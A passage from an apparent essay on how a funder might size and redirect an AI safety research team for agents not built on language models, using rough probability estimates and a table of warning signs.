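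How neglected the problem is matters much more. Suppose 35 people elsewhere, such as roboticists or interpretability researchers, were already doing work just as useful for text-light agents. Five newcomers would then bring the total to 40, A would fall from 139 to about 17, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 31%. A new team should therefore leave known accidents to robotics researchers, who already study them, and concentrate on broader tests of how planners treat people. Before paying for the team, a funder should spend a few weeks finding out who already does such work.

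T and E also vary with the kind of work. A collection of rated clips might have a 60% chance of being useful for later agents, but E might be only 20% because anybody could film such clips later, so the product is 12%. Research on social drives is more likely to miss its target, so T is perhaps 20%, but it takes years of sequential work, so E could be 80% and the product 16%. These are guesses, but they suggest a team shouldn't put everything into whichever project is easiest to finish this year.

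### Signs that should change the allocation

A funder who starts with a small team should decide in advance which signs would lead them to expand, shrink or redirect it. The most useful signs are those outsiders can observe.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A leading language-model company moves a large share of its computers to training agents on video and interaction | Displacement may be close | Enlarge the text-light team |
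| A text-light agent does well in many environments it never trained in, with no language model setting its goals | These agents can be general as well as skilled | Enlarge the team and ask for early access |
| Successful new agents are pretrained on text, video and actions together | Text is staying | Move people to language models or hybrids |
| A robot maker keeps spoken commands but removes the language model's veto | Hybrids are becoming text-light | Move people from written rules to tests and learned filters |
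| The same clips locate a concept such as fright in several unrelated world models | Early work carries over | Enlarge the team even if the probability hasn't changed |
| Automated researchers improve a planner's results on a hidden test of harm to people | Later work will be cheap | Spend more on tests and computers than on salaries |
| Reinforcement learning erases most of the good behaviour that language models get from text | Both kinds of agent need another source of values | Fund work on reward and motives that would serve both |

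A funder can use the calculation to decide how strongly to respond to new evidence. Suppose that a general text-light agent is five times as likely to appear in a world where such agents are going to lead as in one where they aren't. Seeing one should then raise P from 6% to about 24%, which would justify a team of nearly 30 under the middle assumptions. Finding the same concept in several models would leave P unchanged but might raise T from 30% to 60%, which would increase the justified team from six or seven people to about 13.

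Announcements and benchmark records are weak evidence on their own, as the case of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed. A funder should wait until somebody outside the company has reproduced a result and compared it with an ordinary language model or robot policy from the same period. That takes months, which is an acceptable delay if the change is gradual.

If Byrnes is right about how little warning there would be, most of these signs will come too late. He thinks the developers of the new AI might never release an early version. He also expects such an AI to keep learning, so it could fail a test of some ability one week and acquire that ability the next. The signs are therefore a good way to decide when to expand a team, but waiting for them is a bad reason to delay starting one.
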